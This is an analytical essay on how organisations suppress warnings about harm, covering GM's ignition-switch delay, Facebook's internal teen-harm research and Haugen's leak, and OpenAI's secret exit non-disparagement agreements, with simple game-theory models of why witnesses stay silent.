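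By 2007, GM staff had noticed that airbags were failing to inflate in some Cobalts. The accident figures changed markedly with the 2008 model year, but the switch appeared identical before and after, which misled the people investigating the crashes and gave them a reason to look elsewhere. They also failed to use information in GM's databases that connected the airbag failures with the known stalling problem.

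Outsiders had made the connection by 2007. According to the Center for Auto Safety, federal crash investigators had noted movement of the ignition switch in a 2006 crash in Wisconsin, so the government also had part of the answer. At GM, a product safety team tried to reproduce the problems drivers had reported by driving around a company parking lot. By 2011 employees knew that there was a pattern of airbag failures and that the switch might be to blame. An outside law firm warned GM that a jury might award punitive damages because the company had left the problem alone for so long, but the warning did not speed up the investigation. When safety engineers asked DeGiorgio whether he had changed the switch, he said he had not.

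The lawyers therefore knew how much the crashes might cost GM, the early engineers knew that the key slipped, and the safety investigators knew that airbags were failing. DeGiorgio had approved both versions of the part. He maintains that he did nothing wrong, and *DeGiorgio* (Aubernon, 2014) reports his complaint that the press and others had "crucified" him. Whatever he remembered or intended, GM's record system was weak if the company had to rely on his memory to know what was in its cars.

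### The nod, the salute and the words to avoid

Valukas wrote that "although everyone had responsibility to fix the problem, nobody took responsibility", as quoted in Atlanta Black Star's *General Motors Inquiry Cites Years of Negligence Regarding Fatal Defect*. Witnesses told him about what they called the "GM nod", in which everyone in a meeting agreed to a plan and then did nothing about it, and the "GM salute", in which employees crossed their arms and pointed at other people. Valukas found that the switch had passed through "an astonishing number of committees", and he could not work out who, if anyone, had made the decisions.

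The evidence for the two phrases is weak, although they became the best-known part of the report. Aerossurance attributes them to two individuals, one of them Barra, and notes that Valukas himself found it hard to say whether the company's general culture was to blame. The committee papers and the accounting rule are stronger evidence because they show how a proposal could lapse without anyone rejecting it.

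GM also taught its staff to write cautiously. In training slides from 2008, it told engineers to replace "defect" with "does not perform to design" and "problem" with "issue", "condition" or "matter". Fox Business' *GM to engineers* reports that the company also warned them off "widow-maker" and "Hindenburg". The approved vocabulary hid the difference between a rattling dashboard and a car that loses power at speed, which a reader needs to see to decide what is urgent. There is a case for some of this caution, because an engineer who writes "defect" before anyone has examined the part may be wrong, and a plaintiff's lawyer will still read the word to a jury.

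The practice predated the slides. According to CNNMoney's *GM deleted references to engines stalling* (2014), a draft service bulletin on the switch said cars could "stall", but the version GM sent to dealers and the federal regulator in December 2005 left the word out. Dealers had already seen it in the February 2005 notice, so the change mainly kept it from the regulator.

### What happened to Courtland Kelley

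Some employees also had reason to think that persisting would hurt their careers. Courtland Kelley joined GM in 1983 and five years later became a safety inspector, checking finished vehicles in rail yards before they went to showrooms. *GM Corporate Culture Silenced Whistleblower Over Fuel-Leak Recall* (The Truth About Cars, 2014) reports that his concerns included a fuel leak in GM's compact sport utility vehicles. In 2002 GM moved him to a job on the Chevrolet Cavalier, the model that preceded the Cobalt. *GM Safety Inspector was told to 'not find every problem'?!* (SaabPlanet), citing a Bloomberg Businessweek investigation, reports that he was told in that job to "not find every problem that GM might have".

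Kelley sued GM in 2003 under Michigan's whistleblower law, alleging that it had ignored his reports of dangerous faults or been slow to act on them. A court dismissed the case on procedural grounds without deciding whether he was right. He says his career then stalled, although GM still employed him in its quality organisation in 2014.

Steven Oakley, a safety inspector for the Cobalt, told Valukas's team that he had been too afraid to insist on his safety concerns after seeing what happened to his predecessor, according to Business Insider. The predecessor had not complained about the Cobalt's switch, but his treatment seems to have affected how Oakley handled the car. This is one man's account, given after the scandal broke, but it is unusually direct evidence of how organisational silence spreads, because Oakley named the case that had made him cautious.

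### The volunteer's dilemma

Fear does not explain why employees who were willing to discuss the switch in committee after committee left it unrepaired. The volunteer's dilemma, which the opening section introduced and which comes from the sociologist Diekmann (1985), in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, needs no threat of punishment. With *c* as the cost of reporting and *b* as each person's gain if anyone reports, each of *n* people stays silent with probability (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*n*−1)). The chance that all of them do is therefore:

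P(nobody reports) = (*c*/*b*)^(*n*/(*n*−1)).

Suppose that reporting costs a fifth of what each person would gain from the repair, so that *c*/*b* = 0.2.

| People who know | Chance that a given person stays silent | Chance that nobody reports |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 4% |
| 5 | 67% | 13% |
| 10 | 84% | 17% |
| 100 | 98% | 20% |

A single witness would always report, because nobody else could. With two witnesses, the chance that nobody reports is 0.2², or 4 per cent. With ten, it is 0.2^(10/9), or about 17 per cent. However many people know, the chance never rises above *c*/*b*, here 20 per cent.

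These numbers cannot explain a ten-year delay. If ten people faced the same choice in each of three years, the chance that all of them kept quiet every time would be about half of 1 per cent. This estimate is rough, because people who expect another chance next year may behave differently this year. But the model produces years of silence only if *c* is close to *b* or larger. That is plausible in a company, because *b* is what the employee gains from the repair, and most of the benefit goes to drivers he will never meet.

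The model also leaves out much of what happened at GM. In the model, everyone recognises the danger, but GM's engineers did not. One report is enough in the model, whereas drivers, dealers and employees had all reported the stalls. The model's witnesses are identical, but DeGiorgio had more to lose by reporting than anyone else because he would have had to admit to his own decision. A single witness always reports in the model. By Valukas's account DeGiorgio was close to being that witness, yet he denied the change.

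Diekmann's players also cannot share the cost. *The Volunteer's Dilemma with Cost Synergies* (2025) instead lets the cost fall steeply as more people volunteer, which may be closer to the position of employees who sign a letter together. If the cost starts low enough, a larger group can then be more likely to act.

The model fits GM better if volunteering means taking charge of the repair. Each department would have benefited from a better switch, but the accounting rule put the cost on whoever asked for it. On that reading, the remedy is to make one person responsible for the repair and give them the budget for it. Encouraging more people to come forward would have done little, because several committees had already discussed the problem.

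### How the Melton lawsuit exposed the change

Brooke Melton died in 2010 when her 2005 Cobalt crashed. In a report to the federal regulator, GM listed the component involved as "Unknown". Her parents' lawyer, Lance Cooper, sued the company and hired an engineering expert, who took apart switches from different cars and compared them. In 2013 the expert found that somebody had changed the switch without changing its part number, which GM's investigators had missed for years.

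A lawsuit can bring out such facts through *discovery*, the stage at which each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath. Cooper therefore did not need a GM employee to come forward. His client also wanted an explanation, and he had a financial reason to pay for one, whereas GM's safety team had many other cases and no particular deadline.

GM's history shows how slowly disclosure can work. *Ethical Culture and Legal Liability* (Jennings and Trautman, 2016) describes a 1973 memo in which GM engineer Edward Ivey valued a human life at $200,000 and put the cost of deaths in fuel fires at $2.40 per car. An in-house lawyer who found the memo in 1981 wrote that GM would never want plaintiffs to learn who Ivey was. In early cases, GM argued that the memo reflected only Ivey's own thinking, until the lawyer's comments came out in a Florida lawsuit in 1998. The next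 year, a Los Angeles jury awarded $4.9 billion to six people burned in a fuel fire in a Chevrolet Malibu, though the judge reduced the sum.

A company can learn from verdicts like that to repair dangerous cars, or to stop employees from writing frank memos about them. GM's list of forbidden words suggests that it had learned the second lesson. Litigation also usually starts only after somebody has been hurt, and it does not make every document available. Courthouse News reported that around 2015 a judge let GM withhold Valukas's interview notes from people who were suing it, although his finished report was public.

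GM had the expert's finding for ten months before it recalled the Cobalt. Valukas found incompetence and neglect but no deliberate cover-up. The Meltons' lawyers rejected this and said documents from their case showed GM had known it had a safety problem, according to ABA Journal's *Documents show GM knew of ignition-switch issue, says plaintiff's lawyer*.

The September 2015 settlement with prosecutors supports the lawyers' account of the last two years of the delay. GM admitted that some of its staff knew by the spring of 2012 that the switch could disable airbags, and that it had neither told the regulator nor corrected its public assurance of June 2005 that the cars were safe. GM took about 20 months to report the defect, though the law allowed five days. Employees kept the investigation "offline", outside the normal recall process, until they could explain the whole problem. Meanwhile,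 dealers sold used cars with the switch under GM safety certificates. Valukas's explanation that staff misunderstood the danger is still the better one for 2005, but by 2012 enough people understood it that misunderstanding no longer excuses the delay.

### Deaths, penalties and Speak Up for Safety

GM at first linked 13 deaths to the switch, and had acknowledged 15 by the time of the settlement. Its compensation fund, run by the lawyer Kenneth Feinberg, recognised 124. Two senators referred to 124 families when they criticised the settlement in a statement quoted by PBS. Juneau Empire's *GM will pay $900M over deadly ignition switch scandal* reports at least 169 deaths linked to the switches.

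The totals depend partly on what counts as a death from the switch. Ditlow objected that GM limited the number of victims by treating the fault as an airbag defect. He cited Karen King and her four-year-old daughter, who died in 2004 when rising water swept them off a road after their Saturn Ion stalled, deaths that no airbag would have prevented. But his own figure of 2,004 claims of death and injury is too broad, because it includes every such claim GM reported on the recalled models, whatever the cause.

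The federal regulator fined GM $35 million in 2014. Under the 2015 settlement, GM forfeited $900 million and accepted an independent monitor of its recalls and safety statements. Prosecutors agreed to drop the charges after three years if GM complied. The forfeiture came to about $91 for each of the 9.9 million vehicles GM sold in 2014. GM also set aside $575 million to settle most of the civil lawsuits. Prosecutors announced no charges against any employee.

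Fifteen employees lost their jobs after the Valukas report, and GM disciplined five more. Those who left included a vice president for regulatory affairs and a senior product liability lawyer, according to NAFUSA's *Valukas Issues GM Internal Investigation Report* (2014). Valukas cleared Barra and the general counsel, Michael Millikin.

In 2014 Barra also introduced Speak Up for Safety, a programme that encouraged employees to report possible dangers and promised to recognise those who did. No independent evaluation of it seems to be public. GM had issued 54 recalls covering 29 million vehicles by July of that year, but they are weak evidence that the programme worked, because GM was reviewing old faults while Congress and prosecutors investigated the company. Better evidence would be a record of the faults that management first learned about through the programme, and of how the careers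 of the people who reported them fared over the following years.

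## Facebook: internal research made public in 2021

Facebook paid researchers to look for harm from its products, whereas at GM the evidence about the ignition switch was scattered among people who never put it together. The researchers posted findings on an internal message board and presented some of them to the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a product manager, gave regulators, Congress and the press tens of thousands of pages of internal documents she had copied. The company, which renamed itself Meta that October, replied that journalists had misread the research.

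### What teenagers told the researchers

Most of the argument concerned Instagram, Facebook's photo-sharing app. *Facebook Knows Instagram Is Toxic for Teen Girls, Company Documents Show* (Wells, Horwitz and Seetharaman, 2021) quoted a 2019 slide that read "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls". The survey behind it had 22,410 respondents in six countries, according to *The Facebook Files on Instagram Harms*. The researchers divided respondents among several sets of questions, and asked about Instagram's effect on a problem only if the respondent reported having that problem. So fewer than 150 teenage girls answered the question about body image, according to Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*. About a third of them thought Instagram made the problem worse, 22 per cent thought it helped, and 45.5 per cent saw no effect.

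A second study, which staff shared internally in October 2019, combined focus groups of 40 teenagers with a survey of 1,296 American and 1,309 British Instagram users. Respondents reported what troubles they had experienced in the past month and whether any had started on Instagram. According to one slide, 13 per cent of British teenagers with suicidal thoughts and 6 per cent of their American counterparts traced those thoughts to the app. Those percentages came from 16 people, or 0.6 per cent of everyone surveyed. Facebook later noted that the chart left out teenagers who said that none of their troubles had started on Instagram, and that this omission roughly doubled the percentages.

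Other studies were much larger. The children's advocacy group Fairplay describes a Facebook survey that asked 50,590 people in ten countries about comparing their appearance with other people's. In 2021 the company also matched tens of thousands of users' answers with its records of how long they spent on Instagram and what they saw there. The researchers concluded that such comparison was worse on Instagram than on TikTok and Snapchat, because Instagram focuses on the body and how people live. They also thought that most teenagers could manage the effects.

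### What the 2018 ranking change rewarded

Haugen's documents also covered the News Feed, the stream of posts where people spend most of their time on Facebook. In January 2018 Zuckerberg announced that the company would rank posts to encourage "meaningful social interactions" between friends and family. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook but get more out of it. Comments and original posts had been declining, and staff feared users might eventually leave.

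*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) described the point system Facebook used to measure success. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a substantial comment earned 30, with multipliers for how closely the people were connected. Before multipliers, four substantial comments outscored a hundred likes, and a quarrel produces such comments as readily as a friendly conversation does.

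The change slowed the fall in comments and mostly increased the number of people using Facebook each day. Users also found posts from close friends more meaningful. But company data scientists wrote that misinformation and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares", and the new ranking favoured reshares. Jonah Peretti, head of the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained in 2018 that the most divisive posts were doing best. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the change had led it to increase the share of its posts that were negative from 50 to 80 per cent.

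These witnesses had their own interests. BuzzFeed lost traffic after the change, and a political party may prefer to blame an algorithm for its own negative posts. Facebook's spokesman Andy Stone pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. This answers the charge that Facebook caused political division, but not the narrower finding by Facebook's own data scientists that the ranking gave publishers and parties a reason to post angrier material.

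### The remedies that staff proposed

In April 2019 a data scientist proposed limiting "deep reshares", posts that reach people who neither follow nor know the original author. Colleagues later focused on a part of the algorithm that boosted posts it predicted would get comments or shares from people further down a chain of reshares. In spring 2020 Facebook reduced that boost for posts about health and civic matters, after early tests showed that this helped limit false content. It also made changes in a few countries, including Ethiopia and Myanmar.

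Anna Stepanov, who led the team working on the problem, asked Zuckerberg to extend the fix to other subjects. In an April 2020 memo she told colleagues that "Mark doesn't think we could go broad". He was willing to test it but would not launch it if it materially reduced the interactions the 2018 change was meant to increase. This refusal is much easier to trace than anything at GM, because the chief executive heard a specific proposal and made his approval depend on a business measure. But in August 2021, before the documents appeared in the press, Facebook announced that it was expanding tests of a similar change for political posts.

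Nearly all of Facebook's revenue came from advertising, which gave it a reason to protect engagement. When the researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI in 2026, she compared the company with Facebook.

The Instagram researchers suggested showing teenagers fewer celebrity posts about fashion and beauty, more posts from close friends, and "fun" filters instead of beautifying ones. Wells and colleagues do not name anyone who formally rejected these ideas, but they quote objections to them. One employee asked whether celebrities' perfect lives weren't "what IG is mostly about". A former executive said people used Instagram because it was a competition. "We're standing directly between people and their bonuses," a former researcher told the reporters.

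Outside pressure led Facebook to adopt one visible but ineffective remedy. Teenagers had said in focus groups that the number of likes on posts made them anxious, so the company hid the counts in a pilot called Project Daisy. This did not improve overall well-being. Executives still argued to Zuckerberg that a launch would show the press and parents that Instagram cared, and in May 2021 the company made hiding likes optional. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, publicly acknowledged that it had changed little about how people felt.

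### Béjar's email

Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook, returned in 2019 to work on safety at Instagram. He found that users reported far more harm than the company's public figures suggested. KSL's *Execs ignored the damage Instagram does to teens, Meta whistleblower tells Congress* reports his findings that more than a fifth of users felt worse about themselves after seeing others' posts and that 13 per cent had received unwanted sexual advances in the past seven days. Béjar thought the company concentrated on content that clearly broke its rules. A count of violations misses messages that distress a 14-year-old without breaking any rule.

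Béjar raised the gap with Mosseri and two other senior executives, Sheryl Sandberg and Chris Cox. On the evening of 5 October 2021, after Haugen testified, he wrote to Zuckerberg, copying the other three. His email, *Gap in our understanding of harm and bad experiences* (2021), is friendly and begins by saying that Zuckerberg and his team "care deeply about everyone we serve". Sandberg replied sympathetically and Mosseri met him. Béjar, who left the company later that month, says Zuckerberg never answered.

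Béjar (2023) told the Senate that colleagues had reviewed his analysis before he sent it. His warning reached the top of the company intact, unlike the engineers' objection to the Challenger launch, which never reached the NASA officials with the final say. Meta responded in 2023 that surveys like his had led to new features, such as warnings to people about to post a hurtful comment. The public had only just learned of his email, two years after he sent it.

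### How Haugen disclosed the documents

Haugen, who had worked on political misinformation and then on counter-espionage, could read the Instagram studies because staff had posted them where other employees could see them. EPIC's *Senate Committee Hears Testimony of Facebook Whistleblower* (2021) records that she filed complaints with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American regulator that oversees what public companies tell investors, and leaked documents to the *Wall Street Journal*. A complaint to the SEC depends on whether the company misled people, so she did not have to prove that Instagram had made anyone ill.

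The *Journal* began its series on 13 September 2021 and published another article on each of the next few days. Columbia Journalism Review's *Journal series reveals concerns, inaction at Facebook* noted that the newspaper did not explain how it had obtained the material. Facebook therefore had to respond to its own documents for about three weeks before its accuser, Haugen, identified herself on television on 3 October. She testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later.

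During the hearing Stone wrote that Haugen "did not work on child safety or Instagram" and had no direct knowledge of the subject. This was a fair objection to her opinions but not to the slides, which were written by people who did work on Instagram. Facebook also confirmed that two of the main presentations were genuine when it published them with its own notes on 29 September. According to Input, it did so after the *Journal* gave it an hour's notice that the newspaper would publish them.

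Readers could also compare the documents with what the company had said. In May 2021 Mosseri told reporters that the research he had seen suggested Instagram's effect on teenagers' well-being was probably "quite small". In August two senators asked for Facebook's internal research on the subject and received a six-page letter without any of the studies. Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who had warned Zuckerberg about teenage mental health, visited the company in January 2020 for a briefing on its efforts. He says nobody suggested that the company had its own research showing a problem.

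A leak still shows only the part of the record that the leaker chose. Facebook called the documents a "curated selection out of millions", a phrase that Blumenthal (2021), who chaired the subcommittee, quoted back to Zuckerberg while complaining that the company would not release the rest. Facebook's objection somewhat weakens Haugen's broadest claim, made in her written testimony, *Statement of Frances Haugen* (2021), that the company "consistently" resolved conflicts between profit and safety in favour of profit. Her own documents include a limited counterexample, the 2020 repair for health and civic posts.

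### Did the press misread the slides?

Facebook's head of research defended the company in Raychoudhury (2021), *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram*. She objected that the one-in-three figure applied only to girls who already had body image issues. On the other 11 problems in the survey, including loneliness, anxiety and eating issues, more of the affected girls thought Instagram helped than thought it hurt. Among girls who had felt sad, for example, 57 per cent said Instagram made things better and 9 per cent said it made them worse. She added that the research measured opinions and could not show what Instagram caused.

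She was right about which girls the figure covered, although the *Journal* had said that the slide concerned girls "who experience the issues". The researchers themselves had written the misleading headline. Her objection to the small sample is weaker, because a result of one in three from a random sample of 150 girls would put the true share between about 25 and 41 per cent, which is still a lot of girls. The bigger problems are that the sample was not random and that teenagers may be wrong about what makes them unhappy.

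NPR's *Facebook's own data is not as conclusive as you think* (2021) put this to independent researchers. The psychologist Candice Odgers said that most teenagers will say social media or their phones harm them, but that studies measuring their actual use find little or no connection. In Vicky Rideout's nationally representative survey, 43 per cent of respondents said social media usually made them feel better when they were depressed, stressed or anxious, and 17 per cent said it made them feel worse. Her work also suggested that social media had stronger effects, both good and bad, on a small group of severely depressed teenagers, whom a study of averages could easily miss.

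But Facebook's reply has the same weakness, since it relies on teenagers' opinions to show that Instagram helps them with 11 problems out of 12. The reply also does not cover the larger studies. The documents are good evidence that executives had been warned of a possible harm and kept the warning from people who asked about it, but they don't reliably show how many teenagers Instagram harmed. Facebook in 2021 knew less about its product than GM knew about its switch by 2012, but it was in a better position than anyone else to find out more.

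### A paused product, hearings and laws

The quickest result was that Facebook paused its plan for a version of Instagram for children under 13. Mosseri told the *Journal* in September 2021 that the company was still working on it, then announced the pause on 27 September. The pause did not change the existing app. State attorneys general had objected to the plan months earlier without stopping it, so the new publicity probably led to the pause.

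Senate hearings also followed quickly. Facebook's head of safety testified on 30 September, Haugen on 5 October and Mosseri in December. When Béjar testified in November 2023, his email to Zuckerberg became part of the public record.

AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, credits Haugen with influencing the European Union's Digital Services Act and Britain's Online Safety Act. Its summary gives no evidence for this, and she can have played only a limited part, because the European Commission proposed its law in December 2020 and the British government published its draft in May 2021, months before she became publicly known. She testified to both parliaments that autumn and may have strengthened the case for particular clauses.

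The US Congress did less, although the revelations had drawn the most attention in the United States. Blumenthal and Marsha Blackburn, the senior Republican on his subcommittee, introduced the Kids Online Safety Act in February 2022. The Senate passed a version 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it before that Congress ended.

### The trials of 2026

On 24 March 2026 a New Mexico jury found that Meta had broken the state's consumer protection law, in part by hiding what it knew about child sexual exploitation on its platforms, according to AP's *Jury finds Meta's platforms are harmful to children* (2026). The jury set penalties of $375 million. CBS News reported that jurors examined Meta's internal correspondence and reports on child safety and heard from whistleblowers who had left the company. Meta said it would appeal.

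The next day, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded $6 million to a young woman who said she had become hooked on their services as a child (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Both companies plan to appeal.

A third case has the clearest link to Haugen's documents. Twenty-nine states sued Meta in federal court in 2023, after an investigation that followed the *Journal*'s 2021 reports. The trial opened in Oakland, California, in August 2026, and Béjar testified that Meta had consistently put profit before safety. *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (Ortutay, 2026) reported on 26 August that Meta had settled with 47 states before Zuckerberg could testify. The sum was about 8 per cent of Meta's 2025 revenue. Florida rejected the deal as too small. *Meta reportedly paid 2 teens a combined $7 million* (Morris) reported that Meta will withhold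 $5.3 billion of the settlement unless TikTok and YouTube reach similar agreements.

The settlement requires Meta to cap the time children spend on its apps each day, stop notifications during school hours, check ages more strictly and limit features such as like counts. Meta accepted these reforms nearly five years after the documents came out. The limit on like counts may do little, given what Project Daisy found.

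It is harder to tell how much the 2021 documents influenced the two juries, because lawyers can also obtain a company's files through discovery, as the Meltons' lawyer did with GM's, and New Mexico had opened its own investigation in 2023. The usefulness of internal research also depends on the claim. A state that accuses a company of deceiving the public can use a slide to show what the company knew, even if the slide proves nothing about the cause of depression, but a person who sues over her own illness has to connect the product with that illness.

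Meta denies that it designed its platforms to addict young people and says it has been building safety tools for more than a decade. By the end of October 2026 it had settled with two more teenagers around the start of a second Los Angeles trial, according to The Korea Times' *Meta settles with teen in social media depression trial* (2026). That month a New Mexico judge ordered Meta to pay $25 billion in a separate case about data privacy and hate speech, and Meta said it would appeal that order too.

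### Did disclosure discourage research?

When a company studies the harm it does, it creates evidence that can be used against it. After Facebook's research became public in 2021, the company's lawyers had good reason to ask whether a study was worth the risk. The company began to restrict access to information almost immediately. In October 2021 the *New York Times* reported that Facebook was clamping down on its internal message boards, which would make another leak harder but would also make it harder for employees to learn what their colleagues had found.

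The most serious allegations concern virtual reality. In September 2025 the *Washington Post* reported that current and former Meta employees had given Congress documents about research on children who used the company's headsets. The employees alleged that after Haugen's disclosures, Meta's lawyers had begun to screen, change and sometimes block studies of sensitive subjects. According to the *Post*, researchers were advised in one presentation either to involve lawyers, so that legal privilege would protect their findings, or to write more vaguely and avoid words such as "illegal". GM had given its engineers similar advice in 2008.

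Two former Meta researchers, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified to a Senate subcommittee that month. Sattizahn described an interview in Germany in which a teenager said that adults had sexually propositioned his younger brother, who was under ten, in virtual reality. Sattizahn said his superiors ordered the researchers to delete the recording and their written record of the claim.

Meta denied suppressing research. It said that the employees had combined a few examples into a false narrative, and that since the start of 2022 it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety and well-being, in the division that makes its headsets. It also said that privacy law requires companies to delete data collected from children under 13 without a parent's consent. That requirement could explain why the recording was deleted, but it explains less well why the researchers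 could not keep an anonymous note of what they had heard.

The figure of 180 studies is evidence against any claim that Meta stopped such research altogether, but it does not settle the allegation that lawyers influenced what researchers could ask and write down. A list of the studies researchers proposed before and after 2021, with the changes lawyers made to each, would be much better evidence, and only Meta could provide it. Even that list might not isolate the effect of Haugen's leak, because Meta soon faced lawsuits in which plaintiffs could demand the same documents.

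A law can remove some of a company's incentive to stay ignorant of the harm it causes. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess their risks to minors every year and allows approved outside researchers to request their data. Meta still writes the first draft of its own assessment, but in the EU it can no longer avoid assessing these risks by cancelling a study.

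## OpenAI's exit agreements and the 2024 Right to Warn letter

For years OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company and never to mention the promise. Hundreds may have signed by the spring of 2024. The public found out that May, after the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo had refused to sign, and OpenAI dropped most of the terms within a week.

### What leavers had to sign

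Equity *vests* when an employee has earned it, and people in the industry generally assume the company cannot then take it back. But OpenAI's paperwork required anyone who left to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their vested equity. The phrase would have alarmed few recruits, because a general release is normally a promise not to sue over past employment. A lawyer quoted in *Call for Attorneys for OpenAI Employees and Ex-Employees* understood from press reports that a line about this release was the only warning staff received before they left.

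The release went much further than a promise not to sue. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, reproduces its main clauses. The departing employee agreed never to disparage OpenAI to anyone. She also agreed to keep the terms secret "now and forever", so she could not tell people she had promised not to criticise the company. Breaking either promise made her liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur", with no upper limit. Another clause barred her from interfering with OpenAI's relations with its staff, suppliers and investors.

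According to the post, this last clause forbade almost anything that might make OpenAI less valuable. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who had signed, thought it was meant only to stop people from stealing the company's business relationships. The wording fits his reading better, but a departing employee without a lawyer might not have wanted to risk her savings on it.

Some departing employees had little time to find a lawyer. *OpenAI Fallout* (Mowshowitz, 2024) reviews documents that the journalist Kelsey Piper obtained for Vox. OpenAI gave some people seven days to sign and resisted requests for more time, although it relented when they insisted. When one former employee challenged the threat to cancel his equity, the company told him instead that he would be unable to sell it, which would have made it worth little to him.

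OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement terms since at least 2017, when it was purely a non-profit and its staff had no equity to lose. According to Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, the provision that put their equity at risk dated from 2019.

### Why so many people could keep the secret

Departing employees learned the terms of the release when they read it, but those who signed lost the right to describe them. Signers could guess that former colleagues had signed the same release, but they could not safely ask. Nor could they tell current employees what terms to expect on leaving. The signers therefore had something close to mutual knowledge, but the secrecy clause kept it from becoming common knowledge.

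Outsiders could easily mistake the resulting silence for contentment. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* estimated that more than 500 people might have signed non-disparagement agreements, an upper estimate based on an incomplete list of former staff. Some people on the list had moved to government bodies that test AI models, where a promise not to criticise a developer would be a serious conflict of interest, but outsiders could not tell which of them had made that promise.

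The post suggested that former staff who were free to speak should say so publicly, which would make the others' silence more informative. By early June 2024 only five people had publicly reported that OpenAI had released them from the ban on criticism. Piper replied in the comments that the company had released nearly everyone, and that most people had not announced it. One reason for the low count was the secrecy clause. Jeremy Schlatter, who had worked at OpenAI in 2017, received an email releasing him from the ban but thought he was still forbidden to mention that it had existed, so he wrote back to ask for permission.

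The agreements may have suppressed less criticism than their wording suggests. Hilton thought some signers had never noticed the non-disparagement clause. Beth Barnes, who heads the third-party evaluator METR, had signed but assumed the clause did not cover reasonable, factual criticism. She thought ordinary confidentiality agreements did more to keep people quiet, since they already prohibited criticism based on anything learned inside the company. She also mentioned informal penalties, such as less willingness to collaborate on research. Abolishing the exit terms would leave the confidentiality agreements and informal penalties in place.

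### What refusing could have cost Kokotajlo

Kokotajlo joined OpenAI in 2022 and worked on governance and forecasting. He told the *New York Times* that in 2023 he urged the chief executive, Sam Altman, to "pivot to safety", and that Altman claimed to agree but little changed. Kokotajlo resigned in April 2024 and refused to sign the release. His statement of 4 June 2024, reprinted in *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn*, says the paperwork made clear that he would lose his vested equity after 60 days.

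News outlets later valued Kokotajlo's equity at $1.7 million to $2 million, according to AIWI's *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*. He thought it was hard to value but probably made up at least 85 per cent of his family's net worth. If it was 85 per cent, losing it would have left the family with about $300,000 to $350,000.

Suppose that *L* is the equity a leaver would lose, *p* the chance that her freedom to speak makes a difference, and *B* the value of that difference to the public. If she cares about the public's gain as much as her own money, she should refuse when

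*pB* > *L*.

With *L* at $1.7 million, the benefit has to exceed $3.4 million if the chance is one in two, $17 million if it is one in ten and $170 million if it is one in a hundred. Someone who thinks AI may cause a catastrophe can easily put the benefit that high, but not someone who thinks the danger is exaggerated or that nobody would listen to her.

In a LessWrong discussion that simeon_c began in *simeon_c's Shortform*, Kokotajlo wrote that he didn't know whether the sacrifice was worth it or what he would want to say. He wanted to keep the ability to criticise OpenAI later. Another participant asked whether, if Kokotajlo would have given the money to good causes, his freedom to speak was worth more than those donations. One reply was that a secret promise not to criticise a leading developer should disqualify a person from senior jobs in AI safety, so signing would have made him much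 less useful in the future.

The same threat would have been more serious for some colleagues. A departing employee with $1.7 million in equity and $50,000 in other savings would have risked 97 per cent of her wealth, while one with $5 million elsewhere would have risked about 25 per cent. An engineer with no inside knowledge of safety also had less to gain by refusing to sign. A commenter on *OpenAI Fallout* asked who would pay millions for the right to post criticism that hardly anyone would read. The silence of hundreds of former employees was therefore weak evidence that they approved of the company. The public was also most likely to hear from people who were unusually rich or unusually worried, whose views may not have been typical.

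Kokotajlo kept his equity, and OpenAI says it never cancelled anyone's. The threat might also have failed in court. The lawyer in *Call for Attorneys* thought the agreement was unenforceable because employees had received no fair warning of the new terms and got nothing new in return, though he had not seen the contracts or checked California law. But even an unenforceable threat can frighten someone who has a week to decide.

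simeon_c proposed that people who fund AI safety work should compensate Kokotajlo. *AI and Integrity*, a post on a related forum, suggested matching half of what whistleblowers lose, which in his case would have been $850,000 to $1 million. A participant in the LessWrong discussion preferred to pay for a legal challenge. That seems the better use of the money, since one successful case could have removed the threat for everyone.

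Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had dismissed, also refused to sign. By his account, the company offered him equity worth close to $1 million that he had not yet earned when he was dismissed. This was an offer of new money for silence, which is more common than a threat to take back pay already earned. Jacob Coxon faced a different choice again when he left Anthropic in 2026, before any of his equity there had vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

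### From the first report to the reversal

Kokotajlo confirmed on LessWrong on 11 May 2024 that he had not signed. Piper's first report appeared in Vox on 17 May, and she later said that OpenAI contacted him within three hours. Altman apologised on X the next day. He wrote that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity and would not, that the provision should never have been in any document, and that "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He added that the company had been correcting its exit paperwork for about a month, and invited worried former employees to contact him.

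On 22 May Vox published documents that made this hard to believe. OpenAI's chief operating officer had signed the secret agreement, and Kwon had signed a letter telling a departing employee that she had to accept the release to keep her equity. On 10 April 2023 Altman himself had signed the founding papers of the company that held staff equity, as Business Insider also reported. Those papers gave OpenAI broad power to cancel former employees' equity or stop them from selling it.

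Gizmodo thought the documents suggested that Altman had known about the clause in 2023. His signature proves that he approved the papers, but chief executives sign many documents they have not read closely. Mowshowitz thinks it implausible that Altman did not know, because lawyers would not normally insert such an unusual clause without consulting management. OpenAI did not answer Vox's question about the contradiction. The company has a weaker excuse for the spring of 2024, because it was still sending out the old terms on 29 April, although it said it had noticed the problem that February.

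OpenAI made a broader promise on the day the documents appeared, saying it would remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and release former employees from existing ones, unless the obligation was mutual. It also wrote to former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whether or not they had signed the exit agreement.

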